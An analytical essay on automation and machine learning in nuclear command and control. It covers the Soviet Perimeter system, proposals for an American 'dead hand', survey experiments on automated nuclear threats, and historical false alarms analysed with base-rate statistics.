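The Soviet Union came closest to automated launch. Its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, before they could order retaliation. According to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of the journalist David Hoffman's book on the period, the Soviets designed a fully automatic system for firing their missiles, but reconsidered and built a semi-automatic one named Perimeter. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

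The high command first had to switch the system on during a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they found any, the system tested its links to the leadership. According to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in a radio interview with Raz (2009), if the links still worked, the leaders were presumed alive and the system shut itself off. If the links had failed, authority to launch passed to duty officers (three, in Hoffman's summary) in a concrete bunker deep underground. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

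Blair (1993) gave the first public details in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system. He described a rehearsal on 13 November 1984, in which the General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station passed a launch order to a communications rocket at a test site. The rocket flew to within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one missile there took off for a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. Blair writes that in a real war the missiles could have fired without any action by their own crews.

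Accounts differ on how much the officers in the bunker had to decide. Blair mentions only a small team carrying out mechanical procedures, with machines doing the rest. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes the officers as the last safeguard. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, say that humans were to be fully involved whatever happened. *The Dead Hand* (2009), an article with the same title as Hoffman's book, reports that interviews with former Soviet officials raised doubts about whether the system ever entered full service, but also raised the possibility that it was fully automatic. If the officers had a real choice, Perimeter delegated the launch decision to people who might have refused, and so was not an automated launch system.

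Schwartz and Horowitz class Perimeter as rules-based. Its logic amounts to a short list of conditions and did not need machine learning. Russia has disclosed little about the system's present state, but the head of the country's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it existed and was on duty (Ryabikhin 2019, *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed reports that Perimeter's central software uses AI, but cautions that most of what people know about the system comes from rumour.

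The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret from the United States, although a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Thompson gave several reasons. Soviet officials were so secretive that they did not even tell their own arms negotiators, and an enemy who knew about the system might find a way to disable or trick it. He also thought its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader facing a radar warning might have ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles landed. If he was confident that Perimeter would retaliate anyway, he could wait to see whether the warning was real.

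If Thompson is right, Perimeter made the world safer overall but added almost nothing to deterrence, the reverse of what people usually expect from a doomsday machine. That would count against the claim that automation near the launch decision must always make war more likely. However, the benefit depended on a cautious design. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on the ground, which are much harder to mistake than a few bright spots on a satellite image. Blair was less reassured. He thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch but that it clearly rose in a crisis, which is when the leaders would have switched the system on.

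The United States pursued the same goal by delegating authority to commanders. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, they could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The United States also had communications rockets similar to the Soviet ones, but according to Reiner and Wehsener, it never built them into a dead hand because it feared accidents.

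### The argument over an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for an American system is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two deterrence specialists with experience in government or the military. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one might arrive without anyone noticing its launch. An enemy might hope to kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation.

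Lowther and McGiffin considered four ways for the United States to deal with this time pressure. It could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to attack first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. It could place weapons close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Or it could build a command system that used AI to detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They took this last option seriously, but they wrote only that it "may be necessary", warned that AI had many failures, and said that their main concern was to get Washington to face the problem of time.

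The proposed system would have assessed an attack while the missiles were still in flight and chosen a response to match. The Soviet system, Perimeter, could calm a leader because it waited for proof of an attack. A system that launches on its own assessment of a warning loses that advantage, and it could start a war if it mistakes a false alarm for an attack.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) later explained how a president would use such a system. After taking office, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would detect an attack and remind the president of the choice that best fitted it. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and itself authorise the chosen response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell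 the adversary, a version of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

Manual mode is a form of decision support and is much easier to defend, because presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and a choice made calmly in peacetime could well be better than one made in a few minutes of panic. But manual mode would not bind the president to that choice, so it would add little to the credibility of a threat.

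For both modes, Lowther and McGiffin propose that several algorithms of different design must agree before an assessment goes forward, with people stepping in if the algorithms disagree. That would catch some errors, but it could also defeat the purpose of automatic mode, because the algorithms are most likely to disagree during a confusing attack. People would then have to make the decision with some of their few minutes already gone.

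Critics mostly denied that the United States had the problem that Lowther and McGiffin wanted to solve. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) examined the new Russian weapons individually. The Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but over long distances it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities but could hardly reach Offutt Air Force Base, far inland in Nebraska. O'Brien's answer on cruise missiles is weaker. He argues that Soviet submarines already posed the same threat to Washington during the Cold War, but this doesn't show that the United States has solved the problem.

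O'Brien also doubted that a machine would have reliable information to act on, because an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war, then attack the sensors and the links between them once fighting began. He contrasted this with the board game Go, which computers play better than people but in which every piece is visible. The objection still holds as software improves, because better AI might spot some deceptions but could not recover the data that a destroyed satellite would have collected.

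O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to keep control of the forces, such as mobile command posts, backup communications and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Submarines could carry a letter of last resort, which tells the captain what to do if the government no longer exists. Such a letter also lets a dead leader order retaliation, but it leaves the final judgement about what has happened to a submarine crew that has time to check.

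Michael Horowitz, one of the two researchers who ran the later experiments, made the related point in an interview for *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019) that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate losing some warning time. Field notes Lowther and McGiffin's reply that a second strike can happen only after a first strike has landed. That is true, but launching automatically would not stop the missiles already on their way. It might save American missiles from being destroyed in their silos, or destroy enemy weapons that had not yet been fired. Those are war-fighting aims, and they matter to deterrence only if the enemy doubts that enough American weapons would survive.

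In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that his critics expected AI to be perfect when humans are not. He argued that the world has avoided nuclear mistakes because of many layers of protection, and that an AI system would need the same. His point about human error is fair, but one of the existing layers is a person who can decide not to launch, and automatic mode removes that layer when it is most likely to matter.

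Reiner and Wehsener saw no need for a dead hand but wanted experts to ask where machine learning might be useful. They identified about 99 American NC3 subsystems from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged that about 39 per cent were plausible candidates for deep learning. Their examples came mainly from signal processing and communications. One can support AI in those systems without supporting automation of the president's decision.

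### Testing the threat in Britain

The debate about an American dead hand concerned retaliation for a nuclear attack, a threat that most rivals already believe. Schwartz and Horowitz asked the harder question of whether automation could make an aggressor's nuclear threat more convincing. They had no historical example of a state using an automated nuclear system to coerce another, so they ran survey experiments in Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and leads a NATO force in Estonia. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

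The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

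Schwartz and Horowitz then measured the threat's credibility by asking respondents how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. To measure whether the threat works, they also asked whether Britain should join in crossing it.

| Study | Sample | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
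| 1 (September 2023) | 800 UK citizens | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| 2 (February 2024) | About 1,060 UK citizens | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 3 (October 2024) | 117 MPs | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

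In Study 1, 20 per cent of participants who read about the automated system strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that NATO's duty to defend Estonia and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing explain much of that support.

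Automating the threat seemed to do Russia little harm in other ways. It did not make respondents significantly more afraid of Russia in general, more supportive of military spending or less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. In the earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz do report these effects when comparing the automated threat with a vague threat that never mentioned nuclear use. Much of the backlash may therefore come from making an open nuclear threat at all.

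Study 1 told respondents outright that a computer would make the final decision. A real system might let a leader override it, so Study 2 dropped that sentence and the matching one about Putin. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Study 3 used the softer wording with 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order. This provides more information from each respondent, but it also lets respondents see what the researchers are comparing, and some may adjust their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such designs are still valid.

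The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, yet they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, automation worked because it gave politicians an excuse to back down, not because it frightened them.

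The theory predicts that automation makes a threat more credible and that greater credibility makes people give in. Only Study 1, which used the strongest wording, found both effects. In Study 2, automation made the threat more credible but did not reliably make people give in. In Study 3, it made people more likely to give in, but there was no matching increase in credibility. The experiments are good evidence that automation can change how people respond to a nuclear threat, but much weaker evidence about why.

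### From the survey to a real crisis

A real government could not be certain that an adversary's automated launch system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the effects they found as "meaningful but modest" and concede that verifying an automated system would be extremely difficult. A state would not share the system's code, because doing so could reveal a weakness. It would also have a motive to bluff, since a false claim of automation, if believed, would bring the same leverage without the danger.

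If a state claims to have automated its nuclear launch, rivals have good reason to suspect a bluff. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI must not replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this was easy to agree on because neither leader would ever have considered letting AI do so. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the claim might be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war or from an autocrat who distrusted his own army. Spies and intercepted messages could also support the claim.

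If NATO governments thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Putin's machine was really running, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point rise in Study 1 would fall to about 3.7 points. The effect might shrink less than that, because people may react strongly to even a small chance of an uncontrollable machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest this, but all their respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, so the surveys did not test reactions to an uncertain one.

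Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that Putin's threat in the scenario is hard to classify. It is meant to stop NATO from doing something it has not yet done, which is ordinary deterrence, but also to make NATO abandon its existing commitment to Estonia, which strategists would call compellence. Either way, the threat protects an invasion. Critics of AI in NC3 usually use "deterrence" to mean preventing an attack on one's own country or allies, which the experiments did not test.

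However, critics can't dismiss the result on that ground alone. If an automated launch system can make a Russian threat over Estonia more believable, it might do the same for an American promise to defend Estonia, and so ease de Gaulle's doubt that the United States would risk New York to protect Paris. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might also make threats of nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack or a major cyberattack more credible. They still advise NATO not to build such a system, because they judge the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation too great.

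In the theory, the threat gains credibility because no person can stop the launch at the last moment, and a simple rule could achieve that as well as a neural network. The experiments can't separate the effect of AI from that of automation, because the automated version described the system as AI and no group read about a rules-based one. But a program whose behaviour nobody can fully predict seems less suitable than a simple rule, because a threat works best when the target knows exactly what will trigger it and can avoid doing it.

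Perimeter had to recognise nuclear explosions and broken communications. Putin's imaginary machine would have the much harder task of recognising NATO strike aircraft over a crowded war zone, perhaps among Russian aircraft, civilian flights and decoys. That difficulty might give engineers a more practical reason to use machine learning. The more ordinary the act a state wants to deter, the more often its sensors will detect something similar, and the more chances the machine will have to launch by mistake.

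### Leverage and the risk of war

The experiments count against the claim that automation cannot strengthen a nuclear threat, but they do not show that it would make nuclear war less likely. In brinkmanship, a threat gets some of its force from the danger of war, so the same evidence can support both the claim that automation adds leverage and the critics' warning about accidents.

The answers in Study 1 illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that without automation, the chance of nuclear use is 40 per cent if NATO crosses the line and 5 per cent if it holds back. Both figures are invented, though the first is close to the MPs' estimate. If automation adds the increases found in Study 1, roughly 12 and 13 points, the chances become 52 and 18 per cent. The gap between the two chances is NATO's reason to hold back, and it shrinks slightly, from 35 points to 34.

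If NATO expected Russia to switch the machine off in return for restraint, q₀ would stay at 5 per cent and the gap would grow to 47 points. But if Putin can switch the machine off when NATO complies, he can also switch it off when he sees NATO is about to attack. NATO would know this, so the threat would lose some of the credibility that automation gave it.

If NATO is equally likely to cross the line or hold back, the overall chance of nuclear use without automation is 22.5 per cent. If automation cut the chance that NATO crosses the line by nine points, to 41 per cent, and the machine stayed on, the overall chance would still rise to about 32 per cent, because nuclear use would be more likely whether NATO crossed the line or held back. To bring the risk back to 22.5 per cent, automation would have to cut the chance of crossing to about 13 per cent, a far larger effect than any in the experiments.

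The danger would increase if NATO responded by automating its own launch system. As in a game of chicken, giving up the ability to back down works only if the other side can still do so. If both sides automated launch, each system could respond to the other's mistake, and neither leader would be able to back down.

The MPs, by contrast, saw no extra risk of accidents and no extra chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line. With those risks unchanged, nine points less support for crossing would reduce the overall chance of nuclear use from 22.5 to about 19 per cent, though Russia might keep Estonia as a result. Whether automation makes war more or less likely therefore depends heavily on how often the machine would actually fire by mistake, which a survey of people's beliefs cannot measure.

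## False alarms and the statistics of rare attacks

Past false alarms are a better guide than opinion surveys to how often a warning system goes wrong. The fullest public count of them is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of errors. The count covers the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

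Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a missile launch to an infrared satellite. Making the system less sensitive would risk missing a launch, so officers had to sort through many doubtful signals. They began with a missile display conference, a call among the duty officers at four command posts. In 1979, they held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 more about possible threats to North America. Some of the routine conferences were held only because someone had moved or adjusted a sensor. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats.

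If the commander of NORAD, the North American warning command, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people. (Hays's account of the conferences starts at this level.) Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences. The last stage, a missile attack conference with the president, had never taken place.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. In October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the White House that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, once officers had worked out that the missiles were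 coming down in Kamchatka. The other two conferences began with false data inside NORAD's computer system.

### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The pattern was convincing because it came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live display.

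Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, though many accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape.

The alarm led to a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces were alerted. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning, while Kimball (2019) says bombers and missiles went on full alert. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. His memo, in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), was written within two weeks of the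 event, though Brown also had reason to be reassuring.

Officers stopped the alarm by comparing NORAD's display with data that reached them directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the mismatch within a minute. Participants in the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

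The June 1980 alarms began when a faulty chip corrupted the filler messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts. The messages were a safety measure to check that the lines were working. They had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip started replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At 2.26 in the morning on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and soon afterwards it showed 200. In less than two minutes the command ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's display showed nothing unusual for 12 minutes. Then it too showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

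The officers again found no sign of missiles in the direct sensor data. The numbers also followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving reports of different attacks, but more than half an hour passed before the bomber crews could stand down. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because their data took another route, and its staff had no way to see what their computer was sending to the other command posts. Engineers added a software check to catch the error, but it failed when the fault returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

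One of these alarms may have nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, but Forden puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning. Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 fits the hour better, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm.

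### Sunlight and a research rocket

Soviet warning satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. Forden explains that this angle also made the satellites less likely to mistake sunlit clouds or snow for a launch. But shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds, and the system reported several launches. According to Podvig's *Russian Early-Warning System*, later explanations attributed the false alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. Podvig adds that software faults and broken satellites had troubled the programme from the start.

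Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the control bunker, had been told repeatedly to expect a massive American strike. He later told journalists that he had refused to pass the alarm to his superiors because nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The account of his decision comes largely from those interviews.

Petrov's reasoning also matched the purpose of the system. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that the Soviet Union built it to detect a massive attack, since enough Soviet forces would survive a small one to retaliate. He also argues that launching on warning was never Moscow's main plan. If he is right, a report of five missiles would probably not have started a war even if Petrov had passed it on. Forden worries that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles, Petrov would have lost his reason for doubting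 them.

In the fourth incident, the sensors worked. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Such a missile might have been meant to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

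Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to his military advisers, for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of what happened. A former Russian diplomat says the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the missile crews. Podvig thinks it probably got no further than the command centre of the warning forces, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia was doing badly in its war in Chechnya, and some Russian journalists thought Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons.

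The alarm ended within minutes because the radar crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Forden adds that Russian satellites would have shown no launches from the American missile fields. That was good evidence against a massive attack, but it did not rule out a missile fired from a submarine, because the satellites could not detect launches at sea.

### What a classifier could have caught

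A machine-learning classifier that distinguishes missiles from other things can help only if the error was mistaking one for the other. The table applies that test to the four incidents and to the other two American threat assessment conferences. The answers are judgements, since nobody had such a classifier at the time.

| Event | What went wrong | Would a learned classifier have helped? | A simpler remedy |
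|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile | Probably | Check the radar track against a catalogue of objects in orbit |
| November 1979 | Test data entered the live display | Probably not, as the data imitated an attack | Test on separate computers |
| March 1980 | Real missiles had an uncertain destination | Only slightly | Track them for longer |
| June 1980 | A chip corrupted outgoing messages | No, as the fault came after the analysis | Check each message for errors before sending it |
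| September 1983 | Software took reflected sunlight for launches | Perhaps, with the right training examples | View the missile fields from a second angle |
| January 1995 | Crews did not know about a research launch | Probably not | Pass on the launch notice |

Of the four incidents, the 1983 alarm is the best case for machine learning, because the software had to tell reflected sunlight from a rocket's flame. But Forden suggests that the alignment that caused the alarm may have been the first of its kind since the satellites entered service a year earlier. If so, engineers would have had no recorded example for training. They could have simulated one only if they had already thought of the problem, and then they could also have written a rule for it.

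A classifier would have been least useful in the 1995 false alarm, which was set off by a rocket carrying scientific instruments. A general in the Russian warning forces, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, recalled that civilian and nuclear launches look almost the same early in flight. Analyzing the rocket's flame could not have shown what it was carrying.

### Normal accidents

After each American alarm, officials fixed the fault that had caused it. After November 1979, they spent $16 million on a separate test centre. After June 1980, they changed the filler messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and gave NORAD staff a screen showing what they were sending out. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, concluded that these repairs should prevent the same failures, but warned that false signs of a launch could still occur because nobody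 can build a system that covers every exception. GAO (1985) later testified that false events had not stopped.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan explained this pattern with normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed to explain disasters in nuclear power stations and other complicated technology. Perrow argued that systems with interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too fast or too rigidly for people to intervene. Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces and argued that even safety devices can cause accidents, because each one adds parts that may interact with the rest.

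The events of June 1980 fit this theory well. The filler messages were meant to make the system safer. During the alarm, a Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But standard procedure for such conferences required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. NORAD's computer system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, so its designers could hardly have foreseen every interaction.

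Sagan also thought that luck had helped. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. If the chip had failed on the night of the March 1980 exercise, for example, the screens would have shown hundreds of missiles while the satellites confirmed that some really had been launched.

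Officials drew a more hopeful lesson from the false alarms. After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that the system corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had judged the false data correctly. Officers also had time to telephone one another and compare screens, which gave the system more slack than the theory might suggest.

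Normal accident theory does not predict how often catastrophes should happen, so decades without one do not refute it. A false alarm that people caught in time can also count as evidence for or against the theory. The record much more strongly supports the narrower claim that new kinds of false alarm will keep appearing after engineers fix the old ones. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter in 1980 to expect another, unrelated malfunction. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning program that performs well in isolation could still cause trouble once it is connected to the rest of the command and control system.

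### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a warning system classifies 1,000 ambiguous events a year with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it flags one harmless event in 1,000 as an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000 and that the system would almost certainly detect it. The system will then raise about one false alarm a year but a real alarm only about once in 1,000 years, so about one alarm in 1,000 will be real.

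If a is the yearly chance of attack, N the number of ambiguous events and f the false-positive rate, and if detection is almost certain, then

chance that an alarm is real ≈ a / (a + Nf)

With these figures, the share of alarms that are real is 0.001 / (0.001 + 1), or about 0.1 per cent. A system ten times better, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, would raise only one false alarm in ten years. But real attacks would be just as rare, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. An event's base rate is how often it happens, before considering any particular warning. When the base rate is very low, most alarms are false even if the test is accurate.

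All the inputs are assumptions, though some have more support than others. The figure of 1,000 events is of the same order as the 1,622 missile display conferences of 1979, but many of those were routine, and only 78 concerned a possible threat. The false-positive rate has a rough historical parallel in Hart and Goldwater's counts for 1979 and the first half of 1980, which add up to 3,850 display conferences and four threat assessment conferences, a rate of about 0.1 per cent. However, that rate reflects the judgement of people and machines together, and two of the four alarms came from computer faults, which do not depend on how many strange objects the sensors detect. NORAD staff said that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, and even a perfect classifier of sensor data would not prevent those errors.

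The yearly chance of attack is little more than a guess, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. If the chance were one in 100, about one alarm in 100 would be real, or one in 11 with the better system.

In a crisis, the chance that an alarm is real could rise sharply. Suppose a president thinks there is a one in 100 chance of an attack today. At 1,000 ambiguous events a year, the original system has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on any given day, so an alarm today would have an almost 80 per cent chance of being real. But if the president has misread the crisis and the chance of an attack is only one in 10,000, that figure falls to less than 4 per cent. The sensors and software are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the estimate of how likely an attack is, which is a political judgement that a missile classifier cannot make.

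The base-rate calculation therefore partly supports both sides of the argument over AI. Cutting false alarms from ten a decade to one would be a large safety gain, but a peacetime alarm alone would still not justify launching missiles. The gain would also shrink if people trusted the rarer alarms more. If they became ten times as likely to act on each false alarm, the risk of a mistaken launch would be the same as before.

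### What independent sensors add

A second sensor can reduce false alarms much more than a better classifier can, if its mistakes have different causes from the first sensor's. In the earlier example, a satellite system and a radar system must agree before an alarm is raised. If each errs on one event in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will err on the same event one time in a million. With 1,000 ambiguous events a year, a false alarm will occur about once in 1,000 years, as rarely as a real attack, so about half of all alarms will be real.

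Even a small overlap between the satellite and radar errors removes most of this benefit. Suppose 5 per cent of the events that cause a false satellite warning also cause a false radar warning for the same reason. The system would then raise a false alarm about once in 20 years, and only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
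| One sensor, 0.1% false positives | One a year | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One sensor, 0.01% false positives | One in 10 years | About 1 in 100 |
| Two sensors with independent errors | One in 1,000 years | About 1 in 2 |
| Two sensors, 5% of errors shared | One in 20 years | About 1 in 50 |
| Two sensors, all errors shared | One a year | About 1 in 1,000 |

Hart and Goldwater called this pairing of satellites and radar a fundamental feature of the American system. Waiting for both takes time, because the radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. A government that wanted the option of launching before the warheads landed might be tempted to rely on clever analysis of the satellite data alone.

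Separate sensors are not enough to guard against false alarms if their data pass through the same computer. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers sent out false data while the satellites and radars worked normally. Officers recognised the error because data from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also reached each command post directly. Data from the other sensors went only through NORAD.

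A machine-learning model that fuses satellite and radar data into one assessment could remove this protection, because a single flaw or intruder could distort its reading of both. The model might also learn to rely mostly on the satellites and give little weight to radars that detect nothing. An operator who saw only a final score would not know that the sensors disagreed. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional sergeant in 2028 who has always checked warnings against the raw data, until new software makes those data inaccessible. The same kind of check ended the alarm of November 1979.

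Fusion also has advantages. Two weak signals that would each look like noise may together reveal a missile, and a rule that both sensors must agree would miss it. On familiar kinds of event, a good fused model could make fewer errors of both types. A system could keep most of this benefit while also analysing each sensor with a separate program, built by different developers on different training data, and showing operators any disagreement. The fused assessment could then appear beside the separate ones, with a route to the raw data that bypasses the model. In its September 2026 call for software that combines space and missile data, the Pentagon asks for the sources behind each output, which would help. But a record of sources from the same model would not be an independent check.

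### Where machine learning could reduce false alarms

Supporters of machine learning can point to the thousands of conferences in 1979 and 1980 as evidence that officers needed help. Besides Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks, Agahi describes software that could compare the heat pattern of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, adds that such programs could process data much faster than people and would not be angry or afraid.

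The proposal to look for faulty equipment fits the historical record especially well, because technical failures caused several past false alarms. The check that failed on 6 June 1980 was designed to catch a particular error, whereas a program that had learned what normal messages look like might notice a fault nobody had anticipated. However, a real attack would also look abnormal to the program, because its training data would not contain one. It would be fairly safe to let the program flag a suspicious message for operators to check, but much riskier to let it block the message.

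Filters for false tracks can also reduce false alarms just by requiring stronger evidence, but they then miss more real missiles. The base-rate calculation leaves out this tradeoff because it assumes near-certain detection. Missing a real missile is a different kind of accident risk, and it could weaken deterrence if a rival learned of the flaw. Fewer false tracks might still help officers notice a real attack. In 1980, Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

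Agahi reports what the Northrop Grumman software is meant to do but gives no measurements of how well it works. A useful test would count false tracks before and after the software was installed, using data collected after its training ended, and report how many real launches it missed. Fewer false tracks would not lead directly to fewer alarms about an attack, because officers already dismiss nearly all false tracks at the first conference.

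Even a low false-positive rate would take a long time to confirm in service. If a system handles n harmless events without a false alarm, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.01 per cent, the better figure in the calculation above, would take 30,000 events without a false alarm, or 30 years at 1,000 events a year. For a peacetime alarm from a single system to be more likely real than false, the system's rate would have to be below one in a million, which would take 3,000 years to confirm at that pace.

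Developers could shorten the wait by running the software on decades of stored sensor data. This would fairly test how it handles common problems such as falling debris and routine rocket launches, but it would be a much weaker test of how it handles events that have never happened before. For example, Soviet satellite data from before September 1983 might not have included the alignment that caused that month's false alarm.

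## Why machine learning is prone to error in nuclear warning

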